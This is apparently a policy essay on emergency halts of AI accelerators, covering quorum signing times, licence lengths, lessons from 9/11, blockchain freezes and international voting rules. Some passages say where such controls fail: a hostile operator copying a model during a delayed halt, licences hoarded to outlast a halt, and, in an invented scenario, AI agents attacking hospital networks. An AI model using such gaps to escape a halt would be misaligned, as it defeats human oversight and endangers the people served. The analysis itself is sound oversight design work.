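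The Department of Defense requires that the chance of a premature nuclear detonation not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident. A chip designer could set a similar limit on accidental halts, but a limit for each chip would not cover the main danger, which is a failure that affects all the chips. If a million chips each had a one in a million chance per year of halting because of a fault of their own, about one would stop each year. If the system that signs their licences failed for long enough, all of them would stop.

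A mistaken halt is less harmful than a mistaken missile launch because a decision-maker can lift a halt, while a president can't recall a missile. This strengthens the case for letting one official act first. Some harm from a halt may still last, though. Engineers can usually resume an interrupted training run from its last saved state, but restarting the chips won't heal a patient who was hurt when a hospital's system stopped.

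The difference also makes delays more useful for halt orders than for launch orders. *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* discusses a proposal called "decide under attack", in which a president would order retaliation but set a later hour for it. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt it because it might weaken deterrence and worry allies. A halt order that took effect after three hours unless someone cancelled it would not have these drawbacks, but a hostile operator who learned of the order could use those hours to copy a model to other machines.

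A nuclear launch order and a chip halt order differ most in who receives them. A launch order goes to soldiers whom the military has screened and trained, and who expect to carry it out. A halt order would go to chips in many countries, owned by private companies whose staff no president commands, and some of those companies would try to block the order or sue.

The NATO weapons of 1962 are the closest parallel, because the United States put locks on devices that other countries held. But the United States still owned those weapons and its allies hadn't paid for them, whereas a chip buyer has paid for the chip and may have bought it from an American company only because no better chip was available.

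### What a halt body could borrow

**Prepared orders.** The president's emergency satchel, known as the "football", reportedly contains ready-made war plans. The president can choose one or, if there is time, ask for another. Blair says the order that reaches the crews is about half the length of a tweet. A halt body could likewise draft orders in advance for a single cluster, one model of chip or every chip under a treaty, and have lawyers and engineers check them. An unsigned draft is safer to store than a signed stop message, because a thief couldn't use it to halt chips.

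The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* says the American warning system tries to confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites. The system still produced several false alarms during the Cold War. A body that can halt AI chips could ask for two independent signs of danger, such as a developer's report and a cloud company's network records. This would help against a forged warning, but not if the developer ran its own data center and supplied both signs.

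The military tests its command system through exercises. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the emergency call in time, both in exercises and in real events. A halt body would need unannounced drills to learn how many of its keyholders answer the phone at night. It should run them with a separate test key that working chips don't accept, so that nobody could repeat Strategic Command's mistake with a practice order.

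**Separating authentication from the decision.** A missile crew checks that a launch order is genuine but isn't asked whether it is wise. The keyholders who sign a chip halt might see their role differently. If their job is to carry out a regulator's order, refusing on policy grounds is disobedience, and requiring several signatures protects only against theft and impostors. If their job is to judge whether a halt is justified, their signatures are votes, and they need the evidence as well as the order. The founding law or treaty should specify which job they have, because keyholders who disagreed about this could spend the emergency arguing.

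Strategic Command's headquarters or an aircraft could take over if an attack destroyed the Pentagon's war room, and one type of aircraft can launch Minuteman missiles itself. Succession among people has been less orderly. On the afternoon President Reagan was shot in 1981, while he was in surgery and Vice President George Bush was on a flight from Texas, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters that he was in control at the White House, although he was not next in line. A halt body could avoid this confusion by publishing the order of succession and the conditions that trigger it. Each successor would also need working identification codes in advance, because keyholders couldn't safely accept new ones from a stranger during an emergency.

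## How long a quorum takes to sign

Nobody has timed a quorum of keyholders halting AI chips, because no such quorum exists, but the work divides into steps that people have timed in other emergencies. For comparison, American missile crews could launch within about ten minutes of the president choosing a war plan. The table assumes that five of seven keyholders must sign each stop message, and that the chips are in known, connected data centers. All the times are illustrative.

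| Step | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 minutes | Someone notices that something is wrong |
| Confirmation | 30 minutes | Staff rule out a false alarm and work out which chips to stop |
| Reaching keyholders | 66 minutes | Five of the seven answer |
| Authentication | 10 minutes | The caller and the keyholders check each other's identity |
| Deliberation | 60 minutes | The keyholders decide whether to sign |
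| Signing | 2 minutes | They read the message and enter their PINs, and their devices sign |
| Delivery | 1 minute | The message reaches the chips |
| Chip's response | Seconds | The chips check the signature and stop |

The total is about 3 hours and 20 minutes, of which the cryptography takes about one second. FROST, the threshold scheme described earlier, needs two rounds of messages, and a message can usually go around the world in less than half a second. If the coordinator waits 30 seconds for each signer who stops responding before trying without them, a 5-of-7 group can lose two signers and still sign, with a minute's delay. A quantum-resistant scheme with more rounds might need several seconds.

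Keyholders spend most of the signing step reading the message. They shouldn't rush this, because Bybit lost $1.5 billion when its signers approved an instruction they couldn't interpret.

Detection time varies the most. It took ten minutes in a 2025 cryptocurrency theft and about six weeks for the stolen Microsoft key. Some steps can overlap. Staff can start calling keyholders before confirming the danger, and the first keyholders to answer can start talking while they wait for the others.

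### Waiting for the fifth answer

The 66 minutes in the table come from a formula. Suppose that staff alert all *n* keyholders at once, that each takes a time *m* on average to answer, and that they answer independently. Suppose also that a keyholder who hasn't answered yet is as likely to answer in the next minute as in any earlier one. The expected wait for the *k*-th answer is then

m × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)).

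With seven keyholders, the first reply comes after a seventh of *m* on average. Six people remain, so the next reply takes another sixth of *m*, and so on. If *m* is one hour, three of the seven answer in about 0.5 hours, four in 0.8, five in 1.1 and all seven in 2.6, with the last reply alone adding an hour.

These are averages. A 5-of-7 group would take more than two hours about once in 18 emergencies, and a 4-of-7 group about once in 120.

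The wait depends more on the proportion of keyholders who must answer than on how many there are. A quorum of nine out of 12 takes about 1.27 hours, and a quorum of 19 out of 26 takes about 1.26. This holds only if staff alert everyone at the same time. If one person telephoned 26 keyholders in turn and spent ten minutes on each, the nineteenth call would end after more than three hours.

**Travel.** A keyholder on a long flight can't answer, so the others have to make up the quorum. The table still uses the one-hour average for everyone who can be reached.

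| Keyholders out of reach | 4-of-7 | 5-of-7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 minutes | 66 minutes |
| One | 57 minutes | 87 minutes |
| Two | 77 minutes | 137 minutes |
| Three | 125 minutes | No quorum |

If all seven signers live in the same time zone and take four hours on average to answer at night, the fifth reply comes after about 4.4 hours. Spreading them around the world shortens the wait. If four are awake and answer in half an hour on average, while the other three are asleep and take four hours, the fourth reply comes after about 47 minutes and the fifth after 98. A 5-of-7 quorum takes longer because it has to wake someone up, which a 4-of-7 quorum usually doesn't.

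**Correlated outages.** The formula fails if one event cuts off every keyholder. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an emergency begins with a network failure that cuts off all seven for a day. The average wait rises by only half an hour, but in two emergencies out of 100 nobody can sign until the next day. A lower threshold wouldn't help. The keyholders would need another way to communicate, such as satellite phones.

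### How long a licence should last

An order to halt licensed chips takes effect only when their last licences run out. Suppose licences last twelve hours and each chip gets a new one as the old one expires. If the decision to halt comes at a random moment, a chip has between zero and twelve hours left on its licence, so it stops after six hours on average and twelve at worst. In a large fleet whose chips renew at different times, half would have stopped after six hours.

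This schedule leaves no margin for faults: if the network failed for a minute just as a licence expired, the chip would stop. Chips therefore need to renew their licences early, but the time left on a licence also keeps a chip running after a halt order. If a licence lasts for a time *L* and the chip renews it every *r*, the chip will survive any outage shorter than *L* − *r*, and a halt will take between *L* − *r* and *L*.

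| Licence lasts | Chip renews every | Average time to halt | Longest time to halt | Outage the chip always survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 10 minutes | Up to 5 minutes |
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | None |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours | Up to 6 hours |
| 3 days | 1 day | 2.5 days | 3 days | Up to 2 days |

The longest outage a chip is certain to survive is also the shortest possible delay before a halt, so a designer can't make the chip tolerate longer outages without also lengthening that minimum delay.

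Petrie prefers licences that last for days, which would give staff time to bring in new ones by satellite or on storage devices if the network failed. But his estimate of how many licences the chips would use assumes two per security block per day. These are consistent if chips top up twice a day and hold several days' worth in reserve. In that case, a halt would take days.

An isolated data center could receive Dalrymple's ten-minute rulesets by one-way broadcast. That wouldn't work for licences in Petrie's main design, because each chip has to send out a random number before it can receive a licence.

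With Petrie's usage allowance, every licence adds to the total, so an owner could collect a year's worth in a day unless the signing machines limited how many licences each chip could have. The allowance also starts from zero after every restart, so a storm that cut both the power and the network would halt the chips however long their licences were.

The 5-of-7 group above took about three hours to decide, and a twelve-hour licence would add six hours or more, so shortening the licence would save more time than finding quicker keyholders. With ten-minute licences, nearly all the delay would come from the keyholders.

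### One manager and 4,500 aircraft

On 11 September 2001 one official stopped all civil flying in the United States. The 9/11 Commission staff report *Improvising a Homeland Defense* reconstructs the morning from recordings and interviews.

On September 11, 2001, hijacked airliners hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 and 9:03 a.m. At 9:05 the air traffic center for New York closed its airspace. At 9:25 a manager at the national command center in Herndon, Virginia, asked the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) whether to stop all take-offs nationwide. While executives there discussed it, the command center gave the order itself. At 9:42 staff in Herndon learned from television that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, the center's national operations manager, then ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport.

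Sliney gave the order 56 minutes after the first crash, and carrying it out took longer. More than 4,500 aircraft were flying, and commercial and private flights had cleared the sky by 12:16 p.m., according to the National Archives' *Shutting Down the Sky* (2021). The aviation magazine AIN (2007) puts the last landings as late as 2:07 p.m., and later in Hawaii. It also attributes the national ban on take-offs to the transportation secretary and the head of the FAA, but the Commission's account is based on better evidence.

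Sliney's order worked partly because the command center dealt with every air traffic facility each day, so nobody had to look up a number or ask who was calling. The pilots also wanted to obey, whereas a chip smuggler would not.

Decisions that needed several agencies went badly that morning. At 9:36 controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighter jets to intercept United 93, the fourth hijacked airliner. Herndon replied that people well above them had to decide. Thirteen minutes later Herndon raised the request with headquarters, where an official answered that "everybody just left the room". Headquarters never asked the military for help with the flight, which crashed at 10:03.

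The Defense Department had meanwhile opened a conference call to run the response. Operators struggled with faulty equipment and had trouble finding secure phone numbers for the FAA, which joined at 10:17. Its representative had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the decision-makers.

On September 11, 2001, Vice President Cheney authorized fighters to shoot down a hijacked aircraft between 10:10 and 10:15. The order reached the regional air defense center in upstate New York at 10:31. Its commander didn't pass it on because he was unsure of its implications, and the pilots sent from Langley Air Force Base had orders only to identify aircraft. Yet at 10:39 Cheney told the defense secretary that the pilots had the order. Whoever orders a halt of AI chips should therefore get confirmation from the data centers that the chips have stopped.

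The slow chain may also have prevented a disaster. At about 10:30, people in the White House shelter heard that a hijacked plane was five to ten miles away, and Cheney again authorised an attack on what turned out to be a medical helicopter. Officials had also spent part of the morning chasing American 11, which had already crashed, and Delta 1989, which nobody had hijacked. A halt body that skipped confirmation would save half an hour in the illustrative timetable but act on false reports like these.

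### Freezing a blockchain

Cryptocurrency networks are the closest examples of a quorum that has to stop something within hours. A blockchain is a shared ledger, and computers called validators must agree on each change to it. If enough validator operators or other authorised people cooperate, they can stop the whole network or freeze one thief's money.

In October 2022, an attacker forged messages to a BNB Chain bridge between two blockchains and withdrew 1 million BNB, the network's currency, at 6:26 p.m. UTC and another million at 8:43 p.m. The total was worth about $566 million, according to Nansen's *BNB Chain’s Cross-Chain Bridge Exploit Explained*. The network announced a halt about three hours after the hack.

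BNB Chain (2022) said its staff contacted validators "one by one" across different time zones, which delayed the closure. Nineteen of the 26 validators took part, according to Blockworks' *What It Takes to Halt a ‘Decentralized’ Blockchain Like Binance*. If the whole three hours had been spent waiting for them, the formula would give an average response time of about 2.4 hours.

The halt trapped most of the money, but about $137 million had already moved to other networks. The attacker had borrowed about $147 million against the stolen coins, starting within minutes of the first withdrawal. The Block's *BNB Chain resumes service after hacker siphons at least $100 million* (2022) reported that the network restarted after several hours.

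Zak Cole, an engineer quoted by Blockworks, called the speed "kind of sketchy" because someone could shut down a blockchain by sending a message to a group. He compared it with Ethereum, a larger network whose users debated for weeks in 2016 before reversing a $60 million theft. BNB Chain replied that its validators had volunteered, but accepted that it was less decentralised than Ethereum.

**Sui, May 2025.** Thieves took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on the Sui blockchain. ITC.ua's *Cetus Protocol attack* gives the times in UTC:

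- 10:30 The theft begins.
- 10:40 Monitoring systems detect an anomaly.
- 10:53 The Cetus team identifies the cause.
- 10:57 Cetus's main trading pools shut down.
- 12:50 Validators start refusing transactions from the thieves' addresses.

Cetus took 27 minutes to stop its own pools, and the validators took two hours and 19 minutes to start the freeze. Sui carries out a transaction only if validators with more than two-thirds of the voting power approve it, so validators with about a third of that power can freeze an address by refusing its transactions. Keyholders who refuse to sign operating licences would halt chips in much the same way.

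Sui's validators changed a configuration file without a formal vote, Blockworks reported, and about $160 million stayed frozen. *How Did Sui Freeze $160M from a Hacker?*, published by wublock, reprinted one commentator's explanation that Sui's software already had a list of blocked addresses. He thought calling the 113 validators one by one to arrange a freeze would have taken too long. Critics asked what else the validators might freeze, and a user quoted in Cointelegraph's *Sui validators freeze majority of stolen funds in $220M Cetus hack* called Sui "anything but decentralized".

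The following week the validators voted on taking the frozen money back without the thieves' signatures. The Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) set a voting period of two to seven days, required more than half the voting stake to take part and left out the foundation's own stake for neutrality. Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes. The money went into a wallet that needed four of six signatures. Cetus, the foundation and an auditing company held two keys each, and the foundation would sign only if the others couldn't. The software change allowed only two transactions, which the foundation would publish beforehand.

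**Arbitrum, April 2026.** Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a 12-member Security Council that can change its core software if nine members sign. On 18 April someone stole about $292 million from a service called Kelp DAO, according to Miller (2026), in *Arbitrum Security Council Freezes Funds After KelpDAO Exploit*. The council froze about $71 million of it at 11:26 p.m. Eastern Time on 20 April, roughly two days later. (Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) gives 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 a.m. that day.)

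If the members took an hour on average to answer, nine of them would respond in about an hour and a quarter. The rest of the two days went on work such as tracing the money, preparing the software change and arguing about it. Griff Green, a council member, described "countless hours of technical, practical, ethical, and political debate", according to Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO*. Exactly nine members voted for the freeze, but the council needed only nine signatures, so the other three did not necessarily object.

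Most people who replied to the council's notice approved of the freeze. But the council had briefly given itself the power to act as any user, and one commenter pointed out that nothing prevents it from doing so again. Others complained that it had published no criteria for using its emergency powers, and one asked for a full timeline. Another thought slow decisions were also dangerous, and said that Aave, a lending service affected by the same theft, couldn't change its risk settings in time because it had to hold an ordinary vote.

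| Case | Who had to agree | Time from the start of the incident to the order | What people criticised |
|---|---|---|---|
| US air traffic, 2001 | One manager | 56 minutes | Poor coordination with the military; few faulted the landing order |
| BNB Chain, 2022 | 19 of 26 validators took part | About 3 hours | One message to a group could stop the network |
| Sui, 2025 | Validators with about a third of the voting power | 2 hours 19 minutes | About 114 validators could freeze anyone |
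| Arbitrum, 2026 | 9 of 12 council members | About 2 days | No published criteria; very broad powers |

These cases suggest a well-connected quorum can act in two to three hours if its members think the right action is obvious. They involved a theft in progress, which is easier to recognise than a dangerous AI system, and freezing a thief's money did not disrupt services such as hospitals, as halting AI chips could. A halt body should therefore expect a longer debate. One official can still be faster. Rozenshtein describes how a single letter led Anthropic to switch off two models within hours in June 2026.

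### Duty officers and prepared orders

Each keyholder organisation could staff a desk day and night. If duty officers answered in five minutes on average, five of seven would respond in about five and a half minutes instead of 66. Covering one desk around the clock takes about five people, so seven keyholders would need about 35, or 70 if staff worked in pairs. That is a lot of people to employ for an emergency that may never happen, though they could also handle routine licences.

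Duty officers save time only if they can act without waiting for approval. Sliney could order aircraft to land, but the controllers in Cleveland had to wait for a decision from people who had left the room. The keyholders would have to agree in advance which orders a duty officer may sign without asking anyone, such as a halt of one cluster requested by the company that runs it.

The keyholders could also stay connected by a permanent phone line. After the attacks of 2001, the FAA set up the Domestic Events Network, a telephone line that is always open to federal agencies with responsibilities for airspace security. With a similar line, a halt body would not have to search for secure phone numbers, and unfamiliar voices would stand out.

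Prepared plans help too, if people know about them. In 1971, the FAA and the military wrote a plan for clearing the airspace. According to AIN, the officials who grounded the aircraft in 2001 probably didn't know about it and improvised much the same procedure. Arbitrum's council had the authority to freeze money but no ready tool, so contributors had to prepare a software change for its members to check. Sui's validators already had a list of blocked addresses.

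Signing the order in advance, for example at a key ceremony, would save much more time, about 136 of the 200 minutes in the illustrative timetable. But whoever opened the safe would then decide alone whether to issue it.

### A short halt by few, then a vote by many

A provisional halt can stop the chips quickly and leave a larger quorum to decide whether to extend the halt. Suppose any three of seven keyholders can sign a message that stops the chips for 24 hours. The chips then restart automatically unless five of the seven have signed a longer halt. The third keyholder would answer after about 31 minutes on average, 35 minutes sooner than the fifth, and the keyholders would debate the longer halt while the chips were already idle.

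The lower threshold is also easier to meet when keyholders are absent. If each keyholder has a 20% chance of being unreachable, as in the earlier calculations, the chance of reaching fewer than three is about 0.5%, compared with 14.8% for fewer than five. The remaining keyholders have a day to respond.

A lower threshold means a thief needs fewer keys, though. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen, a thief has about a 0.4% chance of getting at least three of the seven, compared with 0.0006% for at least five. Letting two keyholders order the provisional halt would save another 12 minutes but raise the thief's chance to 4.4%, which doesn't seem worthwhile.

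A thief with three keys could stop the chips for only a day if he couldn't repeat the halt. To prevent a repeat, each chip would need to keep a record, even after losing power, that it had carried out a provisional halt, and reject another until five keyholders had signed a reset. If the keyholders forgot the reset and a different emergency arose a week later, they would need all five signatures to stop the chips.

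Someone also has to decide what happens if the vote fails or never takes place. Arbitrum's council and Sui's validators left the money frozen until a vote released it. That was reasonable for stolen money, since a few extra weeks hurt mainly the thief and victims who had already lost it. Idle chips would harm more people every day. If restarting them took five signatures, any three keyholders could keep them idle for good by refusing to sign. An automatic restart avoids this, but three keyholders could then end the halt by refusing to sign an extension, even if the danger remained.

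The length of the provisional halt matters for the same reason. In the Arbitrum case, a 24-hour halt would have expired before the council finished its debate. A 72-hour halt would have been long enough, but it would also triple the damage from a false halt.

With operating licences, two keyholders could respond to an alarm by telling the signing machines to stop renewing licences for the suspect cluster while the full group debates a halt. This would cause very little disruption. If licences last twelve hours and chips renew them every hour, each chip always has at least eleven hours left. If the group decides against a halt after three hours, renewals resume and no chip has stopped, unless one restarted in the meantime. If the group decides to halt, the chips stop three hours earlier than if renewals had continued during the debate.

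## What voting rule an international body could use

Pausing licence renewals for a suspect cluster gives keyholders a few hours to decide whether to halt it, but they still need a voting rule. Within a single country, the law supplies the rule, but an international body would have to write its own, and the treaty plans described earlier contain little about voting. Governments have already agreed on voting rules for sanctions, weapons inspections and epidemics, and have used several of them in emergencies.

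A rule for halts has to settle eight questions:

| Question | Answer that makes a halt easier | Answer that makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask for a halt? | Any member, or the body's own staff | Several members together |
| What evidence do they need? | A credible warning | Data that every member can check |
| Who votes? | Everyone except the suspect's government | Everyone |
| How many must agree? | One | All |
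| What if members don't answer? | The halt goes ahead | Nothing happens |
| How long does it last? | Until the members vote to end it | A fixed number of days |
| Who may extend or lift it? | Few can extend it, and many must agree to lift it | Many must agree to extend it, and few can lift it |
| Who answers for a false halt? | Nobody | Whoever asked for it |

A treaty can combine answers from both columns, for example by letting one member order a halt that expires after three days.

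### Where silence blocks action

The UN Security Council has 15 members, and a decision needs nine votes in favor. On anything except procedure, a single vote against by China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States defeats it. By long practice, an abstention doesn't count as a veto. A member that doesn't answer adds nothing to the nine, so the Council doesn't act if too few members respond.

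The UN Security Council can act quickly when no permanent member objects. On 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, it voted 14 to none to demand that Iraq withdraw. But on 25 February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution against its invasion of Ukraine. The UN Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on enforcement. A halt body that copied the Council's rule could not stop a permanent member's own laboratory if that member vetoed the halt.

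The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has no vetoes. Its 35-member Board can find a country in breach of its obligations by a majority of those voting. In June 2025 it found against Iran by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The Board can report a country to the Security Council, but it can't shut down a reactor, and it has often moved slowly. An opposition group revealed two secret Iranian nuclear sites in August 2002, but many members preferred to keep negotiating, and the Board didn't find Iran in breach until September 2005. It reported Iran to the Council the following February.

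At the World Health Organization (WHO), the Director-General alone declares an international health emergency, after hearing a committee of experts. In July 2022 Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one over mpox, a viral disease, although nine committee members opposed it and only six supported it. Leaving the decision to one person didn't guarantee speed in 2014, when WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in March but Tedros's predecessor didn't declare an emergency until August. The recommendations that follow a declaration aren't binding, and many governments closed their borders in 2020 against WHO's advice. But a halt order would take effect on any chip that accepted its signature, so governments would want much more say in choosing the director who could issue it.

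The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would require more agreement. Any member could request an inspection of a suspected nuclear test (Peace and Health Blog, 2026), but 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve the inspection within 96 hours. Nobody has used this rule, because the treaty can't take effect until certain named countries, including the United States and China, ratify it.

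### Where silence lets action go ahead

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member country can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it. The Council can do so only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and only by a three-quarter majority of all its members within 12 hours of receiving the request. The Council has 41 members (according to the law journal DJILP), so 31 must vote to stop an inspection, and the inspection goes ahead if 11 members don't vote. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The Council's deliberations may not delay the inspectors, according to IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, an analysis from an Indian defence institute.

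The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of another member's sites, yet no member is publicly known to have done so between 1997, when the Convention took effect, and 2025. Diplomats have suggested, among other explanations, that an accuser would invite a counter-demand against its own sites, and that an inspection that found nothing would seem to clear the suspect. A rule that lets one member trigger a halt might go unused for the same reasons.

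The nuclear agreement with Iran applied the idea to the Security Council. Under a 2015 resolution, if one party to the agreement reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto would restore the sanctions rather than block them. Britain, France and Germany triggered the process on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four votes, and they returned a month after the process began. Russia and China called the process invalid and said they wouldn't recognise the result. A halt enforced through the chips themselves might take effect even if some states refused to recognise it.

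Under the test-ban treaty, starting an inspection takes 30 votes in the Executive Council. After the inspectors send a progress report, the inspection continues unless a majority of all Council members votes within 72 hours to stop it. A halt rule could do the opposite, so that a halt starts unless members vote to block it and ends unless they vote to extend it.

| Rule | What it takes to act | If members do nothing | Record |
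|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | 9 of 15 votes and no veto | No action | Same day on Kuwait; blocked on Ukraine |
| IAEA Board | Majority of those voting | No finding | About three years on Iran |
| WHO | The Director-General, after advice | No emergency | Overrode a divided committee in 2022 |
| Test-ban treaty | 30 of 51 votes | No inspection | Not in force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | One member, unless 31 of 41 object | Inspection goes ahead | No known use by 2025 |
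| Iran sanctions | One party, unless the Council votes otherwise | Sanctions return | Used in 2025; Russia and China rejected it |

The treaty's rule for what happens when members don't respond also has to suit the chips' design. If the chips need signed licences to keep running, a missing signature halts them. If they run until they receive a signed stop message, silence could start a halt only if someone, such as the director, already held enough key shares to sign that message.

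### Evidence that some voters can't see

Governments often learn of a danger from spies or intercepted messages and don't want to reveal how. On 5 February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the Security Council what he said was evidence of Iraqi weapons programmes. Part of it came from an Iraqi defector who had made up his story and whom American officials had never interviewed. Other members couldn't question him. Several weren't persuaded, and the Council never authorised the invasion that followed.

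Secret evidence has also been accurate. In February 1993 the IAEA's Board saw American satellite photographs of two sites in North Korea that seemed to hold undeclared nuclear waste. The Board backed the agency's demand for access. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it suspended its withdrawal until 2003. Board members could examine the photographs themselves, and the agency's own measurements supported the same conclusion.

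Under the test-ban treaty, an accuser can support a request only with data from the treaty's own sensors or technical information it gathered within international law. The sensors detect explosions all over the world, and every member receives the data. *ARTICLE IV*, an analysis from the Federation of American Scientists, describes this worldwide coverage as a deterrent to cheating, but no such network exists for AI.

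*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes pausing any training run above a set amount of computing. This would avoid arguments about evidence, because governments can measure computing more easily than danger. The paper mentions proposals for ceilings such as 10²⁵ calculations, and for extra scrutiny of clusters that can perform 10²⁰ calculations a second. Such a cluster would take about 28 hours to reach the ceiling, so inspectors would have some time to act. A panel of experts would lower the ceiling as better methods reduced the computing needed to train a model of the same ability.

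The number is useful for deciding which projects need permission, but it doesn't help against an attack by a finished model, which may need little computing and look like ordinary customer traffic.

For those cases the body would need intelligence. Aarne and Petrie expect national agencies to look for violations and report them to an international body, much as they do with nuclear technology. The body would also keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centers, so members would at least know whose chips they were voting on. A small panel with experts from rival countries could look at secret evidence and tell the members only whether it was convincing. As a further safeguard, in some British immigration and terrorism cases a security-cleared lawyer sees the secret evidence and argues for the accused. But the lawyer usually can't discuss the case with the client after seeing the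 evidence, so a government whose developer was under suspicion might not trust the arrangement.

### An alarm at two in the morning

In this invented case, a halt body has nine members, three of them major powers. At 02:00 one major power, the accuser, reports that AI agents are attacking hospital networks in several countries. It says the agents run on 30,000 accelerators owned by a developer in another major power, the host. The evidence is an intercepted message, and the accuser won't say how it got the message. Stop messages work on the chips, and the keyholders sign whatever the members decide.

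**Unanimity** would require the host country's agreement. The host might vote no if, for example, the developer's staff told it they saw nothing unusual and the accusing country refused to share its evidence. If the host believed the accuser, it could send police to the data center without any vote. Unanimity would therefore add little to what governments can already do, except where the host can't find the chips or a halt has to happen in several countries at once.

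Under a **six-of-nine** rule, with the host voting against, six of the other eight governments must agree. If each takes an hour on average to reply with authority to vote, the sixth reply comes after about 73 minutes. With an hour's debate, the halt would begin at about 04:15. Ambassadors often need instructions from their capitals, so it could well take longer. Any three of the eight could block the halt by refusing to vote on evidence they hadn't seen.

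**A director could order a halt that stands unless the members overrule it.** The accuser can show the message to one trusted official more easily than to eight governments. If the director orders a halt at 02:30, the members have until 14:30 to overturn it. Copying the Chemical Weapons Convention's three-quarters threshold exactly would work poorly here. Three quarters of nine members rounds up to seven, and only seven can vote once the accuser and the host are excluded. All seven would have to vote to overturn, so a false halt could stay in place because one ambassador missed the vote.

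A director who could be dismissed at the next meeting might also hesitate to accuse a company that a major power favours, or be too eager to please whoever brought an accusation. In April 2002 the members of the chemical weapons body dismissed its first Director-General, José Bustani, after a campaign by the United States. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages.

The treaty could let any major power order a halt alone, without evidence. One power could then accuse another and halt its cluster, and the host, thinking this was an attack on its industry, could halt the accuser's largest data centers ten minutes later. The treaty could limit each power to one short halt of one cluster, but it couldn't prevent the second halt without also weakening the power to order the first.

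Now suppose the developer was innocent, and criminals had sent their traffic through its servers to hide its origin. Under the first rule, its chips never stop. Under the second, they stop only if six governments accept the message. The director stops them for some hours, until the mistake is corrected by the members or from the developer's records. If any power can act alone, 30,000 chips stop, along with the accuser's own, while the real attack continues from somewhere else.

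### False halts against missed halts

The members have to decide how sure they must be. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *F* the cost of a false halt and *M* the harm that a halt would prevent. A halt is worth ordering if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means if

p > F / (F + M).

Suppose an accelerator rents for $3 an hour and the attack would cause $500 million of damage. Stopping the suspect's 30,000 chips for a day costs about $2.2 million in lost rent, so the members should act if the chance that the alarm is real is above about 0.4%. That threshold rises to about 13% for stopping a million chips for a day, which costs $72 million, and to about 81% for stopping them for 30 days, which costs $2.2 billion. Lost rent understates the cost because it leaves out the value of what customers were doing with the chips, but the pattern would hold with better figures. The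 members can act on a weak warning if the halt is small and short, but they need much better evidence to widen or extend it.

The formula doesn't determine which voting rule to use. To choose one, suppose the nine-member body hears ten serious alarms a year, one of them real. Each member, and the director, judges independently and is right 80% of the time. A missed halt does 100 times as much harm as a day-long false halt. If the director wrongly orders a halt, the members take six hours to overturn it, so the mistake does a quarter as much harm as a day-long false halt.

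| Rule | Chance of missing a real emergency | Chance of halting on a false alarm | Expected cost per year, in false halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine must agree | 87% | Almost none | 87 |
| Six of nine | 8.6% | 0.3% | 8.6 |
| Director, unless five of nine overrule | 22% | 20%, nearly always overturned | 22 |
| Any one of three major powers | 0.8% | 49% | 5.2 |
| Director, or six of nine if the director doesn't act | 3.3% | 20%, nearly always overturned | 3.8 |

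Requiring unanimity works badly because nine people who are each right 80% of the time all vote for a justified halt only 13% of the time. Letting the director decide alone works worse than a vote because nobody corrects a director who wrongly does nothing. Letting six members order a halt when the director won't removes most of that risk, and this combination works best.

The table assumes that a halt prevents all the harm whenever it comes, but a vote takes about two hours and the director acting alone takes half an hour. If an attack did more than about 9% of its total damage each hour, letting the director decide alone would do better than requiring six votes.

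People who fear extinction will rate the harm of a missed halt far above 100. Above about 160, the least harmful rule in the model is to let any major power order a halt alone. But that rule would also produce more than four false halts a year, and governments would probably leave the agreement, or buy chips without the halt mechanism, long before a real emergency. The model cannot account for either response.

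Its other weak assumption is that members judge independently and honestly. If the host always votes no, the chance that six members approve a justified halt falls from 91% to 80%. If two allies vote with the host, it falls to 26%, because all six remaining members must then agree. Forged evidence would affect every member at once, much as the altered web page deceived all of Bybit's signers, so nine members who all read the same report provide less protection than the table suggests.

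### Ending a halt, and paying for a false one

A veto can make a measure hard to end as well as hard to start. In August 1990 the Security Council imposed trade sanctions on Iraq without an end date, so lifting them took a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto. By the late 1990s France and Russia wanted to ease the sanctions, but they lasted until May 2003, after an American-led invasion had overthrown Iraq's government.

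If a halt has an end date, members that want it to end can veto its renewal. The UN Security Council had to regularly renew its permission for UN aid convoys to enter north-western Syria from Turkey, and the permission lapsed in July 2023 when Russia vetoed an extension. If a halt expired after a week and a major power could veto its renewal, the host would only have to wait.

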